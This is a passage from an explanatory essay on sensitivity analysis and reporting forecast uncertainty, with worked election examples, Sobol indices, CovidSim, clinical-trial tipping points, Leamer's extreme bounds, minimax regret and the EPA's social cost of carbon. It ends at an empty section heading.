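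The runs produce a distribution of outputs, and the next step is to work out how much each parameter contributes to its variance. Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, are a standard way to do this. For an output Y and independent parameters X₁, X₂ and so on, the first-order index of Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The numerator measures how much the output, averaged over all the other parameters, changes as Xᵢ changes. The index is the share of the output's variance we could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ.

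The total index also includes interactions:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every parameter except Xᵢ. If it is zero, we can fix Xᵢ at any value in its range without affecting the output. A parameter whose first-order index is zero may still affect the output through its interactions with other parameters.

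To see the difference in the two-parameter election, suppose s and t are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely. Let x = 2s − 1, which averages zero, and let v be the variance of x. The margin is 2 + 8tx.

- If we fix s, the average of t is ½, so the average margin is 2 + 4x. Its variance is 16v.
- If we fix t, the average of x is zero, so the average margin is 2 whatever t is. Its variance is zero.
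- If both vary, the variance is 64v times the average of t², which is ⅓. That makes 21.3v.

Dividing the first two results by the third gives the first-order indices. They add up to 0.75, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.25, which counts towards both total indices.

| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Split of the undecided (s) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Turnout of the undecided (t) | 0 | 0.25 |

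Modellers often add up the first-order indices to check for interactions. In *How to restart?* (2020), a simulation of coronavirus infections in public buildings, the sum was 0.94, so interactions accounted for only 6% of the variance.

Sobol indices depend on the chosen ranges as well as on the model. If we had evidence that at least half of the undecided would vote, t would range from 0.5 to 1, and its total index would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04. The indices also describe the spread of the output rather than the forecast's conclusion. In this example, B can lead only if more than 62.5% of the undecided vote, and we can't read that threshold from either index.

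### Three inputs behind CovidSim's uncertainty

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who meet at home, at work, and in schools and universities. Its predictions in March 2020 helped persuade the British government to suppress the coronavirus. Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs in the model and investigated which ones made its predictions uncertain.

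The team could not vary all 940 of CovidSim's inputs. Many were irrelevant, such as the settings for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team selected 60 inputs and tested them in exploratory rounds, grouped by whether they concerned the disease, the government's measures or geography. It kept 19 for the final analysis. It treated all values within each input's range as equally likely because it had little reason to prefer one to another.

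Even 19 inputs are too many for a full grid, since trying just two values of each would take 524,288 runs. The team instead started with one value for each input, built a simple approximation of the model from the results, and then added runs for the inputs where CovidSim's output differed most from the approximation. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, which differed in how easily the virus spread and how many intensive-care cases triggered restrictions.

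Three inputs accounted for much of the variance in predicted deaths:

- how far social distancing reduces contact between people
- how long people with symptoms wait before isolating
- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious.

Their first-order indices added up to about 0.50 in the scenario with stricter controls and 0.67 in the other. The first-order indices for all 19 inputs added up to a little under 0.8 and about 0.9, respectively, so interactions between inputs accounted for the remaining variance, about 10–20%.

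Imperial's published prediction for the stricter scenario was 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few unlikely combinations of values gave five or six times as many. The placement of the ranges may explain part of the increase. Imperial had assumed a one-day delay before isolation, but Edeling and colleagues varied the delay from half a day to three and a half days, an average of two days.

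Because the limits were partly arbitrary, the team also compared the relative spread of the outputs with that of the inputs. The outputs varied about three times as much as the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice as much in the other. This ratio depends less on the choice between 15% and 20%, although in a nonlinear model it can still change with the width of the ranges.

The finding that three inputs mattered most applies only to the inputs the team varied. Each scenario had a fixed reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Changing this number and the triggers for restrictions had a large effect on predicted deaths, but the team didn't calculate a sensitivity index for either. The early rounds could also have eliminated an input that matters only in combination with one from another group.

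Neither scenario's distribution captured Britain's recorded death count, and the stricter scenario clearly underpredicted it. Edeling and colleagues suggest the model's structure may be partly responsible, because CovidSim did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes.

### Tipping points in clinical trials

Statisticians who analyse clinical trials have another way to deal with an uncertain range, called a tipping-point analysis. Patients often leave a trial before it ends, and their outcomes are unmeasured parameters. The statistician assumes progressively worse outcomes for these patients until the trial's conclusion fails, then judges whether the value at which it failed is plausible. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends this approach to researchers who struggle to specify a range in advance.

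Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 1,000 patients and a standard drug to another 1,000, and 100 people in each group leave early. Among those who stay, 10% on the new drug have a heart attack, compared with 14% on the standard drug. The main analysis assumes that the missing patients had the same rates as the others in their group, so the totals are 100 and 140 heart attacks. This difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows how high the rate among missing patients on the new drug must be for the difference to stop being significant.

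| Assumed rate among missing patients on the standard drug | Rate among missing patients on the new drug at which significance is lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 14% | 21% |
| 20% | 27% |

The calculation treats the assumed outcomes as if the trial had observed them. In practice, statisticians usually fill in the missing outcomes many times with random draws, which adds uncertainty and lowers the tipping points. If we keep the main analysis's 14% for the standard group, the conclusion fails if the missing patients on the new drug had about twice the heart-attack rate of those who stayed. A rate that high is believable if patients left because they were getting sicker, but much less so if they left because they moved house.

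*Tipping Point Analysis* (Dinerstein, 2018) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the method to IMPROVE-IT, a large trial of ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug. In the published results, adding ezetimibe to a standard statin reduced cardiovascular events by 2 percentage points. But about 35% of participants had left early, and the researchers had assumed that 6.6% of those who left had an event. FDA reviewers thought this was too low. When they used 13.5%, the rate observed in the trial's first year, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The FDA refused to approve the combination for the wider use its maker wanted.

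The tipping point was therefore somewhere between 6.6% and 13.5%, and the reviewers had reached it with a figure from the trial. That figure was a related measurement and could have been too high, because many events happened in the first year and some of the missing patients had been followed for part of that year. The researchers' 6.6% was harder to assess because, according to Dinerstein, neither the published article nor its supplement explained where it came from.

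Regulators now expect companies to vary the assumptions for both groups, as in the table. The American Statistical Association's *Strategies to Assess the Impact of Informative Missingness in Regulatory Submissions* (2026), a conference session on trials that measure the time until an event, reports that agencies recommend a tipping-point analysis with at least two dimensions. It also cites an international guideline, ICH E9(R1), in support of testing conclusions systematically against different assumptions about missing data. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) cites the further regulatory review principles that a sensitivity analysis should estimate the same treatment effect as the main analysis and explore a wide range of assumptions.

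The guidance does not settle which tipping points are plausible. According to the American Statistical Association's session, companies and the FDA often disagree about which scenarios are relevant, and Kardatzke (2025) objects that the method has no standard cutoff like the 5% level for statistical significance. One partial solution is to agree in advance on how the analysis will affect the conclusion. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, which tested therapies for people who had lost language abilities, commits the researchers to calling the result equivocal if plausible assumptions about missing patients can overturn it. The researchers still have to decide which assumptions are plausible, but they cannot change the rule after seeing the results.

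Election forecasters can use the same approach, because a tipping point is a break-even value. In the worked election, A loses the lead when s falls below 0.375, which means B wins more than five-eighths of undecided voters. A forecaster who cannot defend exact limits for s may still be able to judge whether B could win that large a share.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Almost any result looks robust if the range is narrow enough. If s in the election example varies by only 10%, from 0.45 to 0.55, A's chance of winning stays between 62% and 76%. *Modeling COVID-19 vaccine-induced immunological memory development and its links to antibody level* (2022) reports a global analysis with 24,576 combinations of parameters, but every parameter stayed within 10% of its original value. That is a reasonable way to learn which parameters have the most influence near those values. It doesn't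 show how uncertain the results are if a true value could be half or double the original, and testing more combinations within the same range would not help.

Forecasters may also be tempted to narrow a range after seeing an awkward result. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient output. This is harder to do if forecasters choose the range and write down their reasons before running the model.

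The best-known argument against narrow ranges is in the economist Edward Leamer's *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983). He observed that economists often try many statistical models and publish the one they like best, and he argued that nobody should believe a conclusion that minor changes in assumptions can reverse. He wanted researchers to report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions, over a set of assumptions wide enough to be credible to people who disagree with them.

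Leamer tested the claim that executions deter murder, using data from 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all the available variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He imagined five researchers with different views about which variables had to be in the equation. For each researcher, he calculated the lowest and highest estimates he could get by dropping or combining the variables that person considered doubtful.

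| Leamer's imagined researcher | Variables considered essential | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Eye for an eye | Mainly the probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

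Negative numbers mean that executions led to more murders. The rational maximizer's estimates are all positive and fairly close together, so that researcher could truthfully report that the deterrent effect survives every test. This should convince only people who share the researcher's views about the variables. For three of the five researchers, the data allow the conclusion that executions deter murders or that they increase them, and Leamer judged the evidence too fragile to believe.

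Under Leamer's method, a few bad models can make a good result look fragile, because the extreme estimates may come from combinations of variables that fit the data poorly or leave out something important. A forecaster can respond by excluding values that the evidence contradicts, as long as the reason for excluding them doesn't depend on the output they produce.

A range can also be so wide that the forecast becomes useless, like Dominitz and Manski's estimate of 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. This happens easily when a forecaster varies many parameters together and reports the most extreme outputs. If each of ten independent parameters has a one-in-ten chance of being in the worst tenth of its range, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Using that combination to set the lower limit would exaggerate the uncertainty. This calculation assumes independence, but a single cause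 can push several parameters in the same direction, as with polling errors in neighbouring states.

When credible assumptions lead to very different answers, Leamer proposed either suspending judgement or working harder to narrow the assumptions. More data of the same kind will not narrow them. He compared collecting it to measuring the width of a coin by giving rulers to one room of volunteers after another instead of buying a micrometer. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review of the field, supports him on this point. It concludes that sensitivity analysis had a "salutary but not a revolutionary effect" on economics, and gives most of the credit for progress to better research designs, such as real and natural experiments. Election forecasters cannot run an experiment on the coming vote, but they can narrow their assumptions by asking undecided voters which candidates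 they have ruled out.

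## Should the forecaster average over the unknown value or report a range?

A forecaster who has chosen plausible values for an unmeasured parameter can give each value a probability and average the forecast over them, which produces a single probability. Alternatively, the forecaster can leave the values unweighted and publish the sensitivity range.

### What averaging does in the worked election

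In the election example, A has 47%, B has 45%, and a fraction s of the undecided 8% will choose A. Suppose the forecaster's prior for s is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 95% of the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the plausible range used so far.

A's predicted margin is 16s − 6 points, so a standard deviation of 0.1 in s adds an error of 1.6 points to the margin. If this error is independent of the 4-point polling error, the total standard deviation is

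√(4² + 1.6²) = 4.3 points.

A's average lead is still 2 points, and A's chance of winning is 68%, compared with 69% when s was fixed at 0.5. The next table gives the results for other priors.

| Mean of the prior for s | s fixed at the mean | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 80% | 76% |

Moving the centre of the prior by 0.1 changes A's chance by 11 to 15 percentage points, while increasing the prior's standard deviation from 0 to 0.2 changes it by at most 6 points. The spread has less effect because the variances add, and 1.6² is small next to 4². The spread matters more when many voters are undecided. If 25% of the electorate were undecided and A still led by 2 points, a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce A's chance from 69% to 62%.

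Averaging therefore allows for doubt about s, but the answer still depends mainly on where the prior is centred. The average also hides how much the model's forecast varies, from 38% to 90% across the plausible range of s. A reader who sees "68%" can't distinguish this forecast from one in which somebody had measured s and found it to be 0.5.

### The case for a single probability

Forecasters usually believe that some values of the unmeasured parameter are more likely than others. For example, few would consider a 95–5 split of undecided voters as likely as an even one. Averaging over the possible values uses that belief, which a range discards.

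A range can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose someone offers the forecaster two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if A wins and gains $15 if B wins. The second gains $15 if A wins and loses $10 if B wins. Anyone who takes both is certain to make $5. If A's chance is p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second 25p − 10. The two values add up to $5, so at least one bet has a positive average value at any single value of p. But with a range of 38% to 90%, the first bet is worth between −$7.50 and +$5.50, and the second between −$0.50 and +$12.50. A forecaster who accepts only bets with a positive average value across the whole range will refuse both and give up a certain $5.

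The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets, on a coin of unknown bias, to argue that degrees of belief should be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), other philosophers replied that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. His example still shows that people need a decision rule as well as a range to choose how to act.

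The third argument concerns scoring. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of

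p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only if q = p, so any exaggeration makes the expected score worse.

Simple ways of scoring a range fail. If we score it by whichever of its values turns out best, a forecaster can get a perfect score every time by reporting 0% to 100%. If we use the value that turns out worst, a single number inside the range always does at least as well as the range. If we use the midpoint, the forecaster has no reason to report the width honestly. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) confirms earlier proofs that no fixed scoring rule can make an honest range the uniquely best report.

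One proposed solution is to involve the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker tells the forecaster how they might turn the range into a decision, for instance by averaging over it or preparing for the worst case. If the forecaster knew which method the decision-maker would use, they could tailor the report to it. The decision-maker therefore reveals only the probability of each method, and the forecaster's score depends on a random draw among them. This could work between a company and its consultant, but a newspaper's readers don't share a method they could announce.

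Scoring is also less useful for presidential elections than for weather forecasts, because ten elections take almost 40 years and ten results are too few to judge a forecaster well. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The expected success rate is 70%, but the standard error is about 14 points, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with a good forecaster.

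### Why more polls do not correct the prior

With most parameters, a poor prior does little lasting harm because the data eventually outweigh it. Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't happen with s. Let θ stand for everything the polls do measure, such as the decided voters' preferences and the number of undecided. After seeing the polls, the forecaster's beliefs are

p(θ, s | polls) ∝ p(polls | θ, s) × p(θ) × p(s | θ).

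The polls contain no votes from undecided people, so the results are equally likely whatever s is, and p(polls | θ, s) is the same as p(polls | θ). That leaves s only in the last factor, which is part of the prior. It follows that

p(s | θ, polls) = p(s | θ).

Suppose s is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the forecaster gives each value a 50% chance. Any poll result has the same probability L under both values, so the updated chance that s is 0.6 is 0.5L / (0.5L + 0.5L), or 50%. A hundred more polls would change L but leave that chance at 50%.

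Data on how undecided people vote would quickly change the forecaster's 50% probability that s is 0.6 rather than 0.4. If A won 18 of 27 such votes, roughly Trump's count in Pew's 2016 callback study, that result would be about 38 times as likely with s at 0.6 as with s at 0.4, since (0.6/0.4)⁹ ≈ 38. The 50% would become 97%. But pollsters get these answers only after the election.

The forecaster may link s to θ in the prior, for example by assuming that undecided voters split like similar decided voters. New polls will then change the estimate of s, but only through the assumed link, which they do not test. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes this structure for partially identified quantities in general. One part of the prior covers what the data can determine, and the other covers the quantity of interest conditional on that.

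With unlimited data, the forecaster's distribution narrows to the set of values that the data allow, rather than to a single point. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) gives a general version of this result. In the worked election, the polls could at best narrow A's final share to between 47% and 55%. Within that interval, the prior on s determines which results are likely.

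Perfect polls of decided voters would make the choice of prior more important. A would win if s were above 0.375. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for s, A's chance would be 60% if the prior's mean is 0.4, 89% if it is 0.5 and 99% if it is 0.6, compared with 54%, 68% and 80% with the 4-point polling error. The sensitivity range would grow from 38–90% to 0–100%, because A would certainly lose at s = 0.3 and certainly win at s = 0.7.

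### The case for a range

Manski objects to averaging because the forecaster may have no good reason to believe the probabilities used in the average. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He thinks researchers are tempted to make them because other scientists reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple answers.

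Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for a form of incredible certitude in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski 2026) illustrates this with the American debate over climate policy, comparing two official reports from 2025. One, commissioned by the Department of Energy, emphasised the cost of cutting emissions. The other, by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, emphasised the harm from warming and did not discuss that cost. Neither report quantified both the cost and the harm, so a reader could not use them to compare policies.

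Manski also objects to the common practice of resolving such differences by averaging the forecasts of several climate models. Climate scientists often give every model the same weight, though he sees no compelling reason to do so. One defence is that the average forecast has predicted past climate better than the individual models have on average. But with squared errors, algebra guarantees that the average forecast never does worse than the models' average score, so this success is not evidence that the weights are right. Suppose two models predict warming of 2 and 4 degrees and the true figure is 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, while the average forecast of 3 degrees has a squared error of 4. The average forecast scores better than the models do on average, even though both models were too low and the better one was much closer to the true figure.

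Philosophers who favour ranges also worry that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster who must give one number will probably assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and to a coin nobody has ever tossed, despite having far more evidence about the first. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities. The set for the first coin contains only 50%, while the set for the second could run from 0% to 100%.

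Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two beliefs respond differently to new evidence, since one more toss should hardly affect the first but could change the second a lot. They are right, but a newspaper reader sees only the headline probability, which is the same in both cases.

Forecasters sometimes treat all values as equally likely to avoid favouring any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that which prior counts as uniform depends on how they express the quantity. In climate models, for example, the time ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so a uniform prior for one is not uniform for the other. The same thing happens in the worked election if we describe the split of the undecided in three equivalent ways, all covering values of s from 0.3 to 0.7.

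| Quantity with a uniform prior | Limits | A's average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of undecided voters | 0.3 to 0.7 | 67% |
| Votes for A per vote for B among undecided voters | 0.43 to 2.33 | 75% |
| Votes for B per vote for A among undecided voters | 0.43 to 2.33 | 60% |

All three priors are meant to be uninformative about the split, yet A's chance varies by 15 points across them. The sensitivity range is 38% to 90% in every row, because changing the scale does not change the limits.

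### Stern's scenarios for 2016

Three days after the 2016 election, Eugene Stern argued in *The Models Were Telling Us Trump Could Win* (Stern 2016) that forecasters should not have published win probabilities at all. He mainly criticized Sam Wang's 98–99% probability of a Clinton win and the small polling error it assumed. Stern noted that the polls had missed by 1.3, 1.2 and 2.3 points in the previous three presidential elections, so the 2.6-point miss that would have made the race a toss-up was not far-fetched.

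Stern wanted forecasters to do what banks call stress testing, choosing a few important scenarios and running each through the model. His example was Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, when the polls missed by at least 4 points. Clinton would win easily if the American polls were right, but Trump would if they underestimated him by as much as the British polls had underestimated the Leave vote. Stern thought this dependence on polling error should have been the headline, and he praised an article by Nate Silver for working through such scenarios before the American election.

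These two scenarios would have given readers a better warning than "98%" did. But they don't show how likely a 4-point error was, as Stern acknowledged when a reader raised the point. He also chose an error in Trump's favour after he knew the result. A 4-point error in the other direction would have given Clinton a landslide, and a fair set of scenarios would include it.

Stern went too far in treating FiveThirtyEight's 71% as no better than Wang's 98%. The three misses he listed are some evidence of how large polling errors tend to be, so a forecaster can reasonably average over the size of the error, even though Stern called the uncertainty virtually impossible to model. Scenarios are more useful for the direction of the error or how undecided voters will split.

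### The limits of a range are assumptions too

A forecaster who reports a range doesn't have to choose a prior but must still choose the limits. Raising the lower limit for s from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase A's lowest chance from 38% to 54% and make A the favourite across the whole range. The forecaster may find it as hard to defend choosing 0.3 over 0.4 as to defend a prior centred on 0.5.

Leaving out the limits causes another problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. If the forecaster who thinks s is either 0.4 or 0.6 allows the chance of 0.6 to be anything from 0% to 100%, evidence that favours 0.6 by 38 to 1 raises every probability in between, but 0% stays at 0% and 100% stays at 100%. The range is still 0% to 100%, and no amount of further evidence of this kind will narrow it. If the forecaster starts with 10% to 90%, the same evidence produces a range of 81% to almost 100%.

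The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of ranges conclude that total ignorance is never a legitimate starting point. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book influenced the field, accepted that completely open ranges have little practical use but thought nearly open ones could work. On either view, the forecaster has to rule something out before learning anything, and the result will depend partly on what they rule out.

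A range requires fewer assumptions than an average. To report a range, the forecaster has to justify two limits on the unknown value, but not the relative chances of the values between them. Averaging requires a prior, which needs a centre and a shape as well as limits or something like them.

### What forecasters gain by overstating or understating uncertainty

Readers can rarely check a forecaster's assumptions against results, so motives other than accuracy may influence which values the forecaster chooses. Gelman and colleagues describe incentives in both directions.

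Forecasters may overstate their confidence because most readers just want to know who will win, much as a mechanic who admits to not knowing what is wrong with a car may lose the customer to one who offers a confident diagnosis. The media also seem to forgive bold mistakes. After Wang's 2016 forecast failed, for example, he appeared in the *New York Times* explaining the polls. Competition may also encourage narrow intervals, since a forecaster who gives one will look better than rivals if the result falls inside it.

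On the other hand, a bold forecast that fails can damage a reputation more than a bold success improves it. Forecasters who publish 50% intervals will seem more successful if those intervals contain the result 70% of the time. Gelman and colleagues suspect something like this at FiveThirtyEight, where Silver said he preferred fairly conservative choices about unlikely outcomes. In the site's record of political forecasts, events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events given an 80% chance happened 88%. The record covers few separate elections, so these differences could be due to luck.

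Small differences in caution can greatly change the headline probability. In September 2020, the *Economist* model gave Biden an 87% chance of winning, based on a predicted vote share of 54%, plus or minus 2 points. FiveThirtyEight predicted about 53%, plus or minus 3, and gave him a 71% chance.

An overconfident forecaster who averages can choose a narrow prior or centre it on a convenient value, and readers will see only the average. A cautious forecaster who reports a range can widen it until no outcome could prove them wrong. Readers can notice the second distortion more easily because they can see how wide the range is.

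### One decision, two rules

The choice between an average and a range matters to readers when it changes what they do. Suppose a company must decide before the vote whether to build a solar-panel factory. A has promised a subsidy and B opposes it. A full-size factory will earn $4 million if A wins and lose $6 million if B wins. A half-size factory will earn or lose half as much, and waiting costs nothing. If A's chance of winning is p, the full-size factory is worth

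4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

million dollars on average. The company should therefore build if A's chance is above 60% and wait if it is below.

| Decision | Value if A's chance is 38% ($m) | Value at the average, 68% ($m) | Value if A's chance is 90% ($m) | Largest regret ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build full size | −2.2 | +0.8 | +3.0 | 2.2 |
| Build half size | −1.1 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

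With an averaged forecast of 68%, a company that maximises expected value builds the full-size factory. If the forecaster had centred the prior on 0.4, the forecast would have been 54%, the factory's expected value would have been −$0.6 million, and the company would have waited. The decision therefore depends on where the prior is centred, which no pre-election poll can correct.

A company that has only the range can use minimax regret. The regret of a decision is the difference between its value and the value of the best decision the company could have made if it had known s. With w(c, s) for the value of decision c,

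regret(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s).

If A's true chance is 38%, waiting is best and the full-size factory has a regret of $2.2 million. If it is 90%, the full-size factory is best and waiting has a regret of $3.0 million. Under the rule, the company chooses the decision whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the half-size factory. If it could build a factory of any size, it would choose 58% of full size, where the regrets at the two ends of the range are equal. Manski derives the same kind of split for a health planner who can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest.

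Under maximin, another rule for ranges, the company would compare only the worst outcome of each decision and choose to wait. Three reasonable rules therefore lead to three different decisions from the same polls. Manski accepts that when no decision is best for every possible value, nobody can prove that any of them is optimal. He recommends using expected value when the decision-maker finds the probabilities credible, and rules such as minimax regret when they don't.

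Minimax regret has its own weakness, because it depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the forecaster lowered the limit for s from 0.3 to 0.2, A's lowest chance would fall to 24% and the preferred factory would shrink from 58% to less than half of full size. That would happen even if the forecaster thought a value near 0.2 very unlikely, whereas an average would give such a value little weight.

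For many decisions, the choice between an average and a range doesn't matter. Suppose another company would earn $8 million by building if A wins and lose $4 million if B wins. It should build whenever A's chance of winning is above one in three. The whole range of 38% to 90% lies above that threshold, so the company should build whatever s is.

A becomes the favourite when s rises above the break-even value of 0.375, but the first company's decision changes only when A's chance reaches 60%, at s = 0.44. Between these values, the company should still wait even though A is the favourite. A forecast that gives only the break-even value isn't enough for readers with other thresholds to make their decisions.

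### When is it worth measuring the parameter?

The value of information is the amount by which a decision-maker expects to do better after learning something. Suppose the first company uses the prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. It plans to build the full-size factory, so learning s would help only if s turned out to be below 0.44. The chance of that is 27%. In those cases, waiting would save the company an average of about $0.96 million. The value of knowing s is therefore

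0.27 × $0.96 million ≈ $0.26 million.

The company should pay up to that amount for a perfect measurement and less for an imperfect one, such as a survey that presses undecided voters to choose.

The second company would change its mind only if s were below 0.27, which has a 1% chance under the same prior, so knowing s is worth almost nothing to it, even though its forecast is just as uncertain. The width of a sensitivity range is therefore a poor guide to whether a better measurement is worth paying for.

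A company without a prior can't calculate the average saving from knowing s, but the saving can't exceed its largest regret. If the first company intends to build at half size, knowing s could improve its result by at most $1.5 million, so a survey that costs more than that would not be worth buying for any s in the range.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information is never expected to worsen the decisions of people who use single probabilities and maximise expected value. The result is less secure for people who use ranges, because new evidence can make a range wider. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance that A will win most undecided voters is between 10% and 90%. Someone who knows the truth takes a fair coin and considers the sentence "A will win most undecided voters" and its denial. They write the true one on the heads side and the false one on the tails side,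 then paint over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, the forecaster gives heads a 50% chance. If the coin lands with the sentence facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the sentence is true, so the forecaster must now say that the chance of heads is between 10% and 90%. Seeing the denial would have widened the range just as much.

Philosophers call this dilation and disagree about how serious a problem it is. It can occur when indirect evidence supports one conclusion if s is high and the opposite if s is low. Measuring s directly can't cause dilation in the worked election, because knowing s reduces the range to a single probability.

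## Should the published forecast give one number, a range or a full table?

A forecaster who knows how the result depends on an unmeasured parameter must decide how much of that dependence to publish. The table compares four formats for the election example, in which A has 47%, B has 45% and 8% are undecided.

| Format | Example | What a reader learns | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
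| One number | "A has a 69% chance of winning" | Who is the favourite, and how strongly | That the forecaster assumed an even split |
| Number with a range | "A has a 69% chance (38% to 90%)" | How far the number could move | Which assumption moves it, and in which direction |
| Break-even statement | "A is the favourite unless fewer than 38% of undecided voters choose A" | Which assumption matters, and where the conclusion changes | How strong a favourite A is |
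| Sensitivity table | A's chance for each of several splits | The forecast under each assumption | Which row the forecaster believes |

It is wrong to state the break-even point as "A wins unless fewer than 38% of undecided voters choose A", because the polls may also be inaccurate. Even if undecided voters split evenly, A has a 31% chance of losing.

Sam Wang's Meta-Margin in 2016, a Clinton lead of 2.6 points, was a break-even value, meaning that a polling error of that size in her favor would have erased the lead. Readers could compare it with past polling errors, which they could not do with his 98–99% probability of a Clinton win. But a break-even value only helps people who can judge whether an error that large is plausible, and few readers know how far polls usually miss. The tipping-point analyses used in clinical trials have the same limitation.

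### Three prices for a ton of carbon

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) has a sensitivity table that gives a separate estimate of the social cost of carbon for each of three discount rates, in 2020 dollars. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to weigh the benefits of climate rules against their costs.

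| Year of emission | 2.5% rate | 2.0% rate | 1.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |
| 2080 | $280 | $410 | $600 |

A discount rate converts future harm into a value today. The rate matters here because carbon dioxide causes damage for centuries. $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $8 today at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, and about $23 at 1.5%.

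The rates in the table apply to the near future. After that, the EPA lets the rate change with economic growth, using a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is how much less a given amount of well-being counts for each year it lies in the future.

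Economists can forecast g and look for evidence about η in people's behaviour, but they can't measure how much the well-being of people born in 2150 ought to count. Ramsey called giving later generations less weight "ethically indefensible". If consumption grows by 1.5% a year and η is 1, the discount rate is 1.5% when ρ is zero and 2.5% when ρ is 1%. In this simplified case, an ethical disagreement could account for the whole difference between $340 and $120.

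The EPA mostly avoided taking a position on ethics by inferring the discount rate from the interest people accept on safe investments. It acknowledged that this approach has limits, for example that the returns on today's investments may not go to the people climate change harms. Using market rates is therefore also partly a value judgement.

The market evidence also depends on the period chosen. EPA adjusted for expected inflation in three ways and found that ten-year US government bonds returned an average of 1.6% to 2.0% a year between 1991 and 2020, and 2.1% to 2.8% between 1973 and 2020. The two lower rates in the table cover the first range, and 2.5% is about the average of the second.

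The table lets people with different views use the same analysis. Suppose a rule would have cut emissions in 2020 at a cost of $150 a ton. It passes at 2.0% and 1.5%, fails at 2.5%, and breaks even at roughly 2.25%. A rule costing $100 a ton passes at all three rates, so the people arguing about ethics could have agreed on it.

The table leaves out some uncertainty. The EPA combined three models of climate damage with the three discount rates, which gave nine sets of results, then averaged over the damage models to keep the number of estimates manageable. It also left out many kinds of harm, including most damage from extreme weather, and concluded that its figures were probably too low.

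A single figure makes changes over time hard to interpret. Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) reports official estimates of $1 to $7 a ton at discount rates of 3% to 7% under the first Trump administration, $51 at 3% in 2021, and then $190 at 2%. The $1 to $7 estimates also excluded most harm outside the United States. In the EPA's table, each half-point reduction in the discount rate multiplies the 2020 estimate by 1.6 to 1.8. If that pattern holds up to 3%, the new estimate at that rate would be roughly $80. The lower rate therefore seems to explain more of the increase from $51 to $190 than the newer models do.

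### Publishing no number at all

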